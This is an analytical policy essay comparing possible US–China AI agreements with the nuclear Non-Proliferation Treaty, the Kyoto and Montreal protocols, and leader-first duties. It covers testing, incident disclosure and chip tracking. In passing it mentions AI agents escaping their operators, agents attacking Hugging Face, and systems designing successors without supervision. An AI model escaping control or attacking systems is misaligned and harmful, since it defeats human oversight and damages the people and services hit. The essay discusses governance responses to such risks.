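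*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. These deadlocks are therefore weak evidence that unequal duties are wrecking the treaty. But resentment over disarmament is real. *The NPT System Hangs in the Balance* (Kimball, 2026) argues that all five nuclear-weapon states are violating Article VI, since no arms control talks are under way among them. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that negotiators in May dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to start work on a successor to New START. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use.

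### An AI version of the bargain

The best-known proposal to apply non-proliferation to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, and so deter each other from a bid for dominance. They also want states to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect their models' parameters (weights) from theft and build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

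Hendrycks and colleagues liken this to the way the NPT "united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands". The comparison leaves out most of what the NPT does. Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worried far more about West Germany than about terrorists. If the aim is only to keep weapons from private groups, a treaty doesn't need two classes of states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 with China's vote, places the same duty to do so on every state.

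Bessent's stated aim could fit either design. In an interview in Beijing on 14 May 2026, he said that "the two AI superpowers" would agree on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he spoke of putting in "US best practices, US values" and then rolling them out to the world. A Chinese official could accept the description of two superpowers and still object to spreading US values.

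A full AI version of the NPT would go further than either proposal. The leading powers would keep their frontier systems and in return promise to guard dangerous models, share medical, scientific and defensive uses with everyone else, and negotiate limits on their own development. The remaining states would agree not to train frontier systems and would admit inspectors to their large data centres.

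A two-class agreement has advantages over an identical ban. It requires less of the two governments whose consent matters most, because neither has to stop training frontier models. It also limits the number of places where a dangerous model could escape or be stolen. Most other countries would give up little. Kenya, for example, couldn't afford to train a frontier model anyway, and in return for promising not to, it could gain a guaranteed right to use one. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so exporters have a point of control at least as narrow as the one they had with uranium.

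The weak part of the bargain is the leading powers' promise of restraint. Developing countries have waited since 1970 for the nuclear powers to carry out Article VI, so they would have reason to doubt a similar promise about AI. One remedy would be a treaty that expires unless its members renew it. The non-nuclear states had that leverage in 1995 but gave it up when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely.

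### How AI models differ from warheads

The drafters of the NPT could define possession in one sentence because a nuclear explosion is a single event that instruments can detect from thousands of kilometres away. AI has no equivalent event. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models implies a lag of about four months. With estimates this far apart, the two governments would struggle to agree on which countries had reached a given level of capability.

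The line would also go out of date. A warhead from 1966 could still destroy a city, and the parties have never had to revise the date in Article IX. But if open-weight AI models keep trailing the frontier by four months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best by next spring. Training a model to a given level of ability also gets cheaper every year. Dozens of countries would soon be above a fixed line, and the parties would have to renegotiate constantly to keep moving it.

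Frontier AI is also a product that companies sell. The NPT could offer reactors in exchange for giving up bombs because the two are different machines, although uranium enrichment plants can serve both. With AI, the same system is often both useful and dangerous. AsiaOne reported that when Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software this spring, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest US banks to repair them, while officials worried that criminals would use Mythos to attack. A country without access to such a model could not use it to protect its own banks.

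AI's benefits would be easier to share with states in the lower class than those of nuclear technology, because a company can sell the use of a model over the internet and keep the weights. These states could have the benefits without possessing the system, but they would depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

The hardest problem is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice when a few kilograms are missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, without stealing the file. Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a congressional committee in September that Chinese developers distill US models, and that he called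 the term "a polite scientific word for steal". Chips are easier to count than copies of a model, which helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues put so much weight on tracking them, but a chip count cannot establish who has a copy of a given model.

### Three places to draw the line

If an agreement placed the United States and China in a class above all other countries, China would be a recognised AI power alongside the United States, just as it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. That status would fit how China's foreign ministry described the two countries in May. Beijing could also argue that chip controls against a recognised holder of frontier AI no longer served non-proliferation, though it might not win that argument quickly. Washington signed a civil nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but allowed no exports under it until 1998, six years after China had joined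 the NPT.

China would lose much goodwill among developing countries if it joined the upper class of an AI treaty. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that in November 2025 Xi promoted a world AI organisation that would make AI a "public good for the international community". This July he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An AI version of Article I would forbid Chinese companies to publish the weights of any model above the line, so China would have to withhold the most capable of the models it has offered to share with friendly countries. Critics could accuse China and the United States of plotting a monopoly,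 as the Chinese press accused the United States and the Soviet Union in 1968. Sha's story suggests that China could limit this loss of goodwill by having developing countries sponsor the treaty first.

If an AI agreement put only the United States in the upper class, China would be in the same class as countries with no frontier developers. Chinese companies would have to stay below a set level of capability and admit inspectors, while American companies would have neither obligation. The NPT's cut-off date put every state that had already tested a bomb in the upper class, including France and China, although neither supported the treaty.

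The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. Under this US proposal, the United States would have kept its bombs until an international authority controlled nuclear materials everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves oppose an American monopoly on superintelligence, because they expect China to act against it rather than wait to accept US terms. China would almost certainly refuse to join a US-only class system, and refusing would do little harm to its standing among developing countries, where it could again present itself as an opponent of monopoly. Such a treaty would also be hard to reconcile with the relationship of "balance and reciprocity" that Bessent said in November he wanted, as ChinaTechNews.com reported.

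Negotiators could avoid ranking states by drawing the line between companies instead, based on their capability level and regardless of where they are. At first, most or all of the companies above the line would be American. The effect on China would depend on whether other companies could cross it later. If the treaty barred them, it would freeze the American lead and in effect be the US-only design. If any company could cross by accepting the same safety duties, neither government would rank below the other, and Chinese developers could enter as they caught up. China would also find the treaty easier to justify to developing countries, since an Indian or Brazilian company could qualify too.

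An upper class open to any company that qualified would be much easier for Beijing to call non-discriminatory, but it would do less to stop proliferation. Each new member would be another holder of dangerous models, whereas the NPT limits the number of nuclear powers by recognising no new ones.

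## Common but differentiated responsibilities in climate and ozone treaties

The main climate and ozone treaties require rich states to do more than poor ones, or to act sooner. Diplomats call this principle common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The NPT does the reverse, putting lighter duties on the states that already had nuclear weapons. China has had the lighter duties in both the climate and ozone treaties since the early 1990s. An AI agreement that followed CBDR would probably give the heavier or earlier duties to the United States.

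### The principle and its grounds

Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Under Article 3.1, in the text on UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a page of the UN's climate secretariat, states should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Developed countries should therefore "take the lead". The convention has no formula for how much more they should do. Article 3 and the preamble, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, do contain three separate reasons for unequal duties:

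- Past contribution to the harm: developed countries had produced the largest share of emissions up to 1992.
- Capacity to act: some states have more money, engineers and working institutions than others.
- The need to develop: people in developing countries emitted little each, and would have to use more energy to escape poverty.

The three grounds often apply to the same countries, but not always. By 1992 Ukraine had burned coal for a century, so its past contribution was large, but its collapsing economy left it little capacity to act. Qatar was rich but had emitted little in total. The United States distinguished between the grounds when the convention opened for signature at the Rio summit. It accepted a leading role for developed countries because of their wealth and expertise, but put on record that it recognised no liability for the past.

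Article 3.5 adds that climate measures should not be a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade". The convention is built on unequal duties, and its warning about discrimination concerns trade barriers. A Chinese negotiator could cite this to argue that later deadlines for China would be fair and that US chip controls are unfair, although the clause has no legal force outside climate policy.

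### Kyoto's binding targets for a fixed list

Annex I of the UN climate convention lists by name the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe. The richest of them also appear in Annex II, which obliges them to help pay for developing countries' efforts. China is in neither annex. Annex I countries were meant to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United Nations University describes this as a voluntary goal.

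The UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Together, the listed countries had to bring their emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average over 2008 to 2012. Individual targets ranged from a cut of 8 per cent for the European Union to an increase of 10 per cent for Iceland. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7 per cent, Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and China had no target. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because the Senate objected to a treaty that bound America and not China. Canada withdrew in 2012.

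Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final data for the 36 countries that took part fully in the protocol and found that all of them complied. Nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted slightly more than their limits and covered the excess with emission credits from elsewhere. As a group, the parties beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

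Most of that surplus had little to do with climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", the drop in emissions when the Soviet bloc's economies contracted. They also estimate that the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. On these figures, a group that included both countries and had no hot air would have exceeded its combined emissions target by roughly 0.8 billion tonnes a year. Kyoto is therefore good evidence that states will comply with unequal duties they have accepted, but much weaker evidence that those duties cut emissions substantially.

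China produced 11 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to chinadata.live's *CO2 Emissions*, a compilation of Global Carbon Project data. People's Daily Online's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026), citing the latest Global Carbon Budget, puts China's share of fossil emissions in 2026 at 32 per cent. Over the same period, world emissions rose from 22.3 billion tonnes to the 38.2 billion projected in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). China accounts for about three-fifths of that increase.

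China is still not listed in Annex I. The convention provided for a review of the annexes by the end of 1998, but the parties can move a country only with its approval, and few countries agree to take on heavier duties. South Korea and Singapore are also outside Annex I, though both are now richer than several countries in it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments largely worked around the problem by asking every state to set its own target.

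China benefited from the Kyoto Protocol as it was and had little reason to seek a new list of countries with emission targets. It ratified the protocol in 2002 with no target of its own and became the largest seller of credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, through which companies in listed countries paid for emission cuts in developing ones.

### The Montreal Protocol's later dates

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It initially covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans at the time, and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries must phase out the same chemicals as other countries, but they have later deadlines.

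Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualifies for the extra time if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. By comparison, Americans used more than a kilogram per person a year in the mid-1980s. A qualifying country may delay compliance by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs", but its annual consumption may not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime.

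China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, a year after the parties agreed in London to create a fund, financed by developed countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Article 5 ties developing countries' duties to that help. A developing country that cannot comply because it has received too little money or technology can notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

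The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* lists 1996 as the deadline for developed countries to phase out CFCs completely and 2010 as the deadline for developing countries. The gap grew to fourteen years because developed countries first agreed to stop by 2000 and then moved their own deadline earlier. The parties have never applied the delay automatically. For hydrobromofluorocarbons, which hardly anyone used, the Secretariat's *Annex C* lists 1996 as the deadline for both groups.

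Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which leave the ozone layer alone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the treaty. The Kigali Amendment splits the developing countries in two. China is in the larger group, while India, Pakistan and eight other hot countries have later dates because some substitutes work less well in high temperatures. The schedules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* allow the United States and China these amounts of HFCs, as a percentage of each country's own baseline:

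| From 1 January | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90 | No limit |
| 2024 | 60 | 100 |
| 2029 | 30 | 90 |
| 2034 | 20 | 90 |
| 2035 | 20 | 70 |
| 2036 | 15 | 70 |
| 2040 | 15 | 50 |
| 2045 | 15 | 20 |

Under the Kigali Amendment, China makes its first 10 per cent cut in HFCs ten years after the United States, and its 80 per cent cut eleven years after. (The United States ratified only in 2022, so its first cut, due in 2019, did not bind it at the time.) The final limits are close, at 20 per cent of baseline for China and 15 per cent for the United States. The American baseline uses consumption from 2011 to 2013 and the Chinese one uses consumption from 2020 to 2022, each with an allowance for older chemicals. World consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, so a later baseline allowed much more consumption. It also gave factories a reason to produce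 more before the baseline period ended.

The Kigali Amendment allows decades for the switch to new air conditioners, but one of its duties has no grace period. Factories that make certain refrigerants also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn this gas instead of venting it, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2J* requires every party with such factories to destroy it as far as practicable. The duty applied to Chinese plants as soon as the amendment took effect for China in September 2021, according to NRDC's *China Accepts Kigali Amendment, Will Phase Down HFCs*.

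The ozone treaty has done better than Kyoto. Its parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and the UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's draft anniversary briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that all but one of the developed countries have met their first HFC targets and that almost all countries in China's group froze their HFC consumption on time. Developing countries' consumption peaked in 2022, before their first deadline.

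The one serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been close to zero, had been rising for several years. A second team traced at least 40 per cent of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illegal production sites, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had detected the gas in the air, a way of catching violations that an AI agreement would not have.

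Later deadlines for developing countries explain only part of the Montreal Protocol's success. A few dozen companies made most of the CFCs, and affordable substitutes were soon available, whereas Kyoto's limits affected nearly every power station and car. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. But the later deadlines and the fund seem to have brought in China and India, which had stayed out of the original deal, and without them the phase-out would have failed.

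### Past contribution and AI

Little academic work applies CBDR to AI. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the principle as an example of tying a state's duties to its capabilities, but it concerns human rights, not the control of dangerous systems. Whether the principle suits an AI risk agreement depends on whether the reasons behind it still hold.

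Past emissions matter for the climate because carbon dioxide accumulates. Carbon dioxide from coal that a Manchester mill burned in 1900 is still warming the planet. The 2026 Global Carbon Budget estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still keep warming to 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate, according to Europa Press' *Las emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026). Countries that industrialised early have used most of the allowance that all countries share.

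AI risk has no such allowance. If OpenAI deletes an old model that nobody has copied, that model stops being dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 caused damage for which OpenAI may owe compensation, but the attack did not reduce the world's capacity to tolerate later ones.

A Chinese official could answer that knowledge accumulates even if danger does not. Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in almost all current language models, in 2017. American companies then showed that larger training runs produce more capable models, and started the race that now worries both governments. Model weights also accumulate once a developer publishes them and others copy them.

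This is a fair point about how the problem arose, but a poor basis for dividing duties. Researchers from many countries, including China, built the field, and the same papers made AI both dangerous and useful. If published model weights count as a lasting contribution to the risk, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the largest contributors. The argument would therefore increase China's duties as well as America's, and there is no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide for comparing the two countries' contributions.

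### Capacity and AI

The argument from capacity applies much better to AI. To test a model properly before release, a company needs specialists, spare chips and time, and a government needs inspectors who understand the results. American developers have more chips, and several have had large safety teams for years. The fixed cost of a testing laboratory would also be a greater burden for a small Chinese company than for OpenAI. It makes sense for those who can already comply to start now, and for others to start once they have built the capacity they need.

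China does not appear to lack capacity. Alibaba and Tencent can afford a testing team, and the Chinese government already supervises its technology companies closely. The gap in capacity between the United States and China is small compared with the gap between either country and Kenya. If the United States accepted limited capacity as a reason for differentiated obligations, it could reasonably insist on measuring that capacity, company by company if necessary, and the resulting grace period might be short.

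A second, stronger objection is that a developer with a highly capable model it cannot control is more dangerous than one that can control its model. With CFCs, the world could wait ten more years for poor countries to stop using them, because each refrigerator added only a tiny amount to a slow process. An AI developer's lack of capacity is a reason to help it or to stop it from running the model, not to excuse it from the duty. Limited capacity can justify giving a country more time to build laboratories and train inspectors, but not more time to start keeping dangerous agents off the open internet.

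### The need to develop and AI

In 1992, developing countries mainly needed energy to grow. They could not connect villages to the grid or build steelworks without emitting more, because the clean alternatives were too expensive. The parallel argument about AI is that poorer countries need it for medicine, schooling and industry, so safety rules should leave them room to catch up.

The claim is sound for using AI but much weaker for training frontier models. A hospital in Gansu that wants software to read X-rays needs a good medical model, not the most capable autonomous agent. An agreement could restrict the few training runs that carry extreme risks and leave ordinary models alone. Coal did not allow that separation, because burning it to generate electricity also released the carbon dioxide that warmed the planet.

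China's best reply is that it cannot count on buying what it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and the US government restricts the chips on which Chinese companies would train their own, so China has to develop advanced models at home if it wants the benefits. This reply is strong for general-purpose models at or somewhat below the current frontier, but weaker for practices such as letting AI systems design their successors without supervision, which no hospital or factory depends on today. The United States could also weaken the argument by selling China access to American models, though China would then depend on a foreign supplier.

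There is also a legal difficulty. Kriebitz and colleagues note that states have long contested the right to development, although the UN General Assembly declared it in 1986, with only the United States voting against. American negotiators would find it easier to accept extra time for China if the reason were practical, such as a shortage of trained inspectors, than if China were owed it as a developing country.

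### The same final duty on different dates

These grounds favour Montreal's design over Kyoto's. If past contribution matters little, there is no good reason to exempt China permanently, but differences in capacity can justify a delay. Both countries would then accept the same final duties in one agreement, but the duties that take time to prepare for would start earlier for the United States.

The delay would have to be far shorter than in the ozone treaty. Suppose that from January 2028 US companies must have independent experts test any model that can break into computer networks, and that Chinese companies must do the same a year later. If Chinese models trail American ones by four months, Chinese companies would match the first tested American models in about May 2028. They could then release equally capable models without testing for about eight months. American companies would call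 this a handicap, and it would leave a gap in safety.

A ceiling like the one in Article 5 could close that gap. A developing country keeps its extra time only while it stays below 0.3 kilograms per person. A Chinese developer could similarly keep its extra time only while its models stay below a set level of capability. Once a model reached that level, the full testing duty would apply, whatever the date. The rule would be nearly symmetric for the most dangerous models. The later deadlines would mainly matter for slower work, such as setting up a national testing institute or admitting foreign inspectors.

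Some duties in an AI agreement should apply without delay, as the duty to destroy HFC-23 does. One is reporting a serious incident over the channel that the two governments agreed on in September, because reporting requires a telephone and a competent official more than money. Another is stopping an agent that has escaped its operators.

An AI agreement would also need a substitute for the ozone fund. China can pay for its own laboratories, so expertise would probably matter more than money. American companies could share test methods and ways of monitoring agents. Beijing might also ask for chips, citing the Montreal Protocol's promise of technology transfer, but an advanced chip can be used to train a more dangerous model as easily as to test an existing one. It would also be unwise to copy the protocol's clause that suspends enforcement when help falls short, because a government could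 then let its companies run an uncontrolled system on the grounds that promised help was late.

Chinese negotiators would probably regard such an agreement as non-discriminatory, since China accepted later dates for CFCs and again for HFCs, when it was already the world's largest HFC producer, as Down To Earth reported. But both arrangements favoured China, so it is unclear from them how it would judge one that gave it only a few extra months and no chips. Beijing has also described China as a leading AI power, and may not want an AI treaty to class it as "developing". The drafters could avoid the label by writing a date next to each country's name.

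## The case for heavier duties on AI leaders

To give the United States heavier duties without calling China a developing country, negotiators could adopt leader-first duties, which are heavier or earlier for the state or companies with the most advanced AI. These duties would currently fall mainly on the United States, but they would pass to China if Chinese companies took the lead.

Supporters point out that dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the most capable model, so the company that trains it exposes everyone else to a new danger. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a similar claim in September 2026 when he wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

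The developer also knows the most about the danger. Its engineers have seen how the model behaved in training, and they may have used it for months before outsiders could try it. Leading developers can also best afford precautions. Supporters conclude that the leaders should act without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

A pause by the leader would also do more to reduce risk than a pause by a follower. It would slow progress on the most capable models, and the leader could lose some ground without falling behind. If a Chinese company in second place paused, it would fall further behind while the most capable model in the world remained as dangerous as before.

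If both countries had the same testing rule, it would apply to US companies first for as long as they lead. The case for extra duties therefore depends on work that the rule doesn't cover. The first company to build a model with a dangerous ability has no existing test to copy, so it has to work out how to measure the ability and contain the model. The next company could avoid most of that work if the first one shared its methods, but a testing rule alone doesn't require sharing.

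### China's argument about the largest nuclear arsenals

China has long argued that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals bear a "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament, so the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before anyone asks China to negotiate. In 1978, the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament also agreed that the nuclear-weapon states with the most important arsenals had a special responsibility.

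China used the formula in 2019, when Donald Trump wanted a three-way arms-control agreement with Russia and China. The Chinese foreign ministry refused that May and kept refusing. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the US delegation put Chinese flags in front of empty seats and published a photograph. The next month Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would be happy to join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he did not expect this to happen.

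The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals. These totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement:

| | January 2020 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,375 | 5,459 |
| United States | 5,800 | 5,177 |
| China | 320 | 600 |

In 2020 the United States had about 18 warheads for each Chinese one. A common ceiling near the American level would not have restrained China, and one at China's level would have required the United States and Russia to give up about 95 per cent of their warheads. A freeze would have made the gap permanent. China therefore had a reason beyond convenience for its refusal, since none of these simple equal rules would have produced a deal that all three countries could accept.

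By 2025 the ratio had fallen to about nine to one, mainly because China had nearly doubled its arsenal. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Beijing's position has not changed. In its arms-control white paper of November 2025, the State Council repeated that the states with the largest arsenals have a special and primary responsibility, and called on them to make drastic cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. The paper also said that China keeps its own forces at the minimum its security requires, but did not give a number of warheads.

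In 1982 China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, told the UN that the other nuclear states should join in disarmament once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. The United States and Russia have since reduced their stockpiles by more than three-quarters, but China long ago replaced the figure with a vaguer demand for drastic cuts. An American negotiator could reasonably fear that China would likewise remain a follower in an AI agreement for as long as it chose. An agreement that places duties on the leader first would need to fix the point at which the follower takes them on.

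In nuclear policy, China wants the states with the largest arsenals to accept heavier duties on weapon numbers, but it wants the same rules of conduct for all. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has proposed a treaty in which all five nuclear-weapon states would make that promise to one another. The equivalent in AI would be to limit American training runs earlier than Chinese ones, while holding both countries to the same rules on what AI agents may do. This is an inference from nuclear policy, and Chinese officials may not want to take the same approach to AI.

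### Leader-first proposals for AI from China

The clearest Chinese request for the United States to go first came in an article by Liu Chong, published just after the September summit. Liu directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), a story for the South Korean news agency Newspim, relayed the South China Morning Post's account of the article.

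Liu wants the two governments to begin with a common language for AI risk. They would agree on how much autonomy makes an agent dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He does not ask them to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology or model parameters. He thinks the cooperation should continue even if the technological competition gets worse.

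Most of this would apply equally to both countries. The exception is disclosure, where Liu argues that US companies should take the lead in publishing information about AI risks because many of the most advanced American models are closed, which worries outsiders. This differs from arguing that the leader creates the most risk, since Liu's reason would weaken if an American company published its model's parameters, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Liu's reason also suits China, whose leading developers publish many of their models' parameters. But published parameters don't reveal whether a company's agents escaped during a test, so Chinese companies would also have plenty to disclose.

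Liu also objects to a few leading companies deciding in practice how the world governs AI, so he wants the leaders to provide more information without gaining more authority. This could become a point of dispute, since the companies that design the first safety tests will often set the standard for everyone. American officials might see that influence as fair compensation for going first. Chinese officials would probably ask to help design the tests, especially after Bessent's remark in May about spreading US values.

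Liu's article does not show what the Chinese government wants. He doubts that negotiators can draw clear red lines while the technology changes so quickly, and he prefers responses that tighten as the risk grows. In the first issue of a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, instead recommends red lines and "scientifically defined risk thresholds." Two senior CICIR researchers would hardly differ on this if Beijing had already settled its position.

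The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains a more formal proposal. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run by the Chinese government. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and academics from Britain, Germany and Russia, but everyone in the writing group came from the conference or institutions in China.

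They recommend a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism" that would assign each country duties based on its development, technological capacity and existing governance. Frontier developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and people affected by those models would have a right to supervise. They cite two precedents in an appendix: the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and the World Trade Organization's special treatment for developing countries.

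The lighter duties seem meant mainly for poorer countries. The problem identified in the appendix is that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and have little say in the rules. The evidence elsewhere also concerns countries much poorer than China. According to the World Internet Conference, Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and AI chips there cost 10 to 30 times as much as in rich countries, relative to income per person.

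The paper does not specify whether China would bear the heavier duty. It notes that private investment in AI was nearly 12 times higher in the United States than in China in 2024. It also states that most of the 100 companies that dominate corporate research spending are in the United States, the European Union and Japan, without mentioning China. A Chinese diplomat could use these passages to claim lighter duties. But the heavier duty falls on "technologically leading developers" of any nationality, so on a plain reading it would cover Alibaba once its models reached the frontier.

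It is unclear how many Chinese scholars apply the climate principle to AI by name. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft on global AI governance that Tsinghua University and Alibaba circulated for comment in 2024, contains the premises for such an argument but does not make it. One passage places China among the developing countries that trail the United States in core AI capabilities and may continue to do so for some time, while another calls China one of the front-runners in the global race. The draft recommends that China seek equal power, equal opportunities and equal rules.

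Other Chinese statements assign a special responsibility to both countries together. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told a forum in Beijing in November 2019 that the United States led in AI innovation and China came next, with strong results in applying the technology. She then said the two countries had a "greater responsibility" to think about what to do (Fu 2020, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*). A headline in the state-run People's Daily Online, *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026), likewise refers to "major countries" in the plural. On the American side, *AI risks* (2026), an opinion piece by Joe Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, also describes a special responsibility that the two AI superpowers share.

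China can easily present itself as a minor nuclear power because its arsenal is a fraction of the size of the American and Russian ones. It would find this harder in AI, since its foreign ministry called both China and the United States leading AI powers in May. If Chinese negotiators asked for duties that fall first on the leader, they would have to say publicly that China was behind.

### What a leader could do first

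The competitive cost of going first varies a great deal from one duty to another:

| Duty | What the leader would do | Competitive ground lost |
|---|---|---|
| Incident disclosure | Report escapes and break-ins by its agents to both governments | Little or none, if the report leaves out how the model works |
| Sharing test methods | Show others how to detect dangerous abilities and contain agents | Little or none for most methods |
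| Funding safety research | Pay for research that any country can use | None if it pays in money, some if it gives up computing time |
| Earlier outside testing | Admit independent testers before its rivals have to | Some, because testing can delay a release |
| Earlier limits | Cap or slow its training runs before its rivals do | A lot |

US companies already disclose more of what Liu wants disclosed than Chinese companies do. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries and found that 60 per cent of the American companies, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks from their products. The American Security Project is a Washington think tank critical of China's AI strategy, and its review counted only public documents, so it would have missed anything that Chinese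 companies told their regulators. Even so, a rule that American companies publish first would largely confirm existing practice, while a symmetric rule would require bigger changes in China.

Disclosure can still harm the company. An honest account of a break-in may lead to lawsuits, help other attackers, or reveal what an unreleased model can do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the planned US–China incident channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. A confidential report to both governments would avoid some of these problems, but it would be less useful to everyone else at risk.

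Some test methods are too sensitive to share freely, even though the United States would also benefit from safer Chinese models. A developer can use a set of hacking exercises to measure how dangerous a model is, but can also train a model on them to make it better at hacking. Companies could publish their general methods for containing agents and give the most sensitive tests only to government institutes. Liu similarly suggests that mature safety techniques should become public goods for defensive use.

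Earlier testing shortens the American lead. If Chinese models trail American ones by four months, a month of testing that applies only to US companies reduces the gap at release to three. Losing that month may be acceptable for a model that could shut down a hospital. A four-month halt in American training would eliminate the lead if Chinese companies kept up their pace. They might slow down too, because some of them train their models on the outputs of American ones, as Bessent has complained, and would have less new material to use.

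Chinese officials have little reason to fear an American halt that leaves China free to continue, but they are suspicious of proposals to slow everyone down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Beijing sees such calls as an American effort to assert technological dominance, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026). Her comment followed Amodei's call to slow down while keeping the lead. A leader that accepted earlier limits and gave up some of its lead would give Beijing much better evidence that it was worried about safety. The main obstacle to this part of the argument is that Washington would have to accept a smaller lead.

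### Who has created the risk so far

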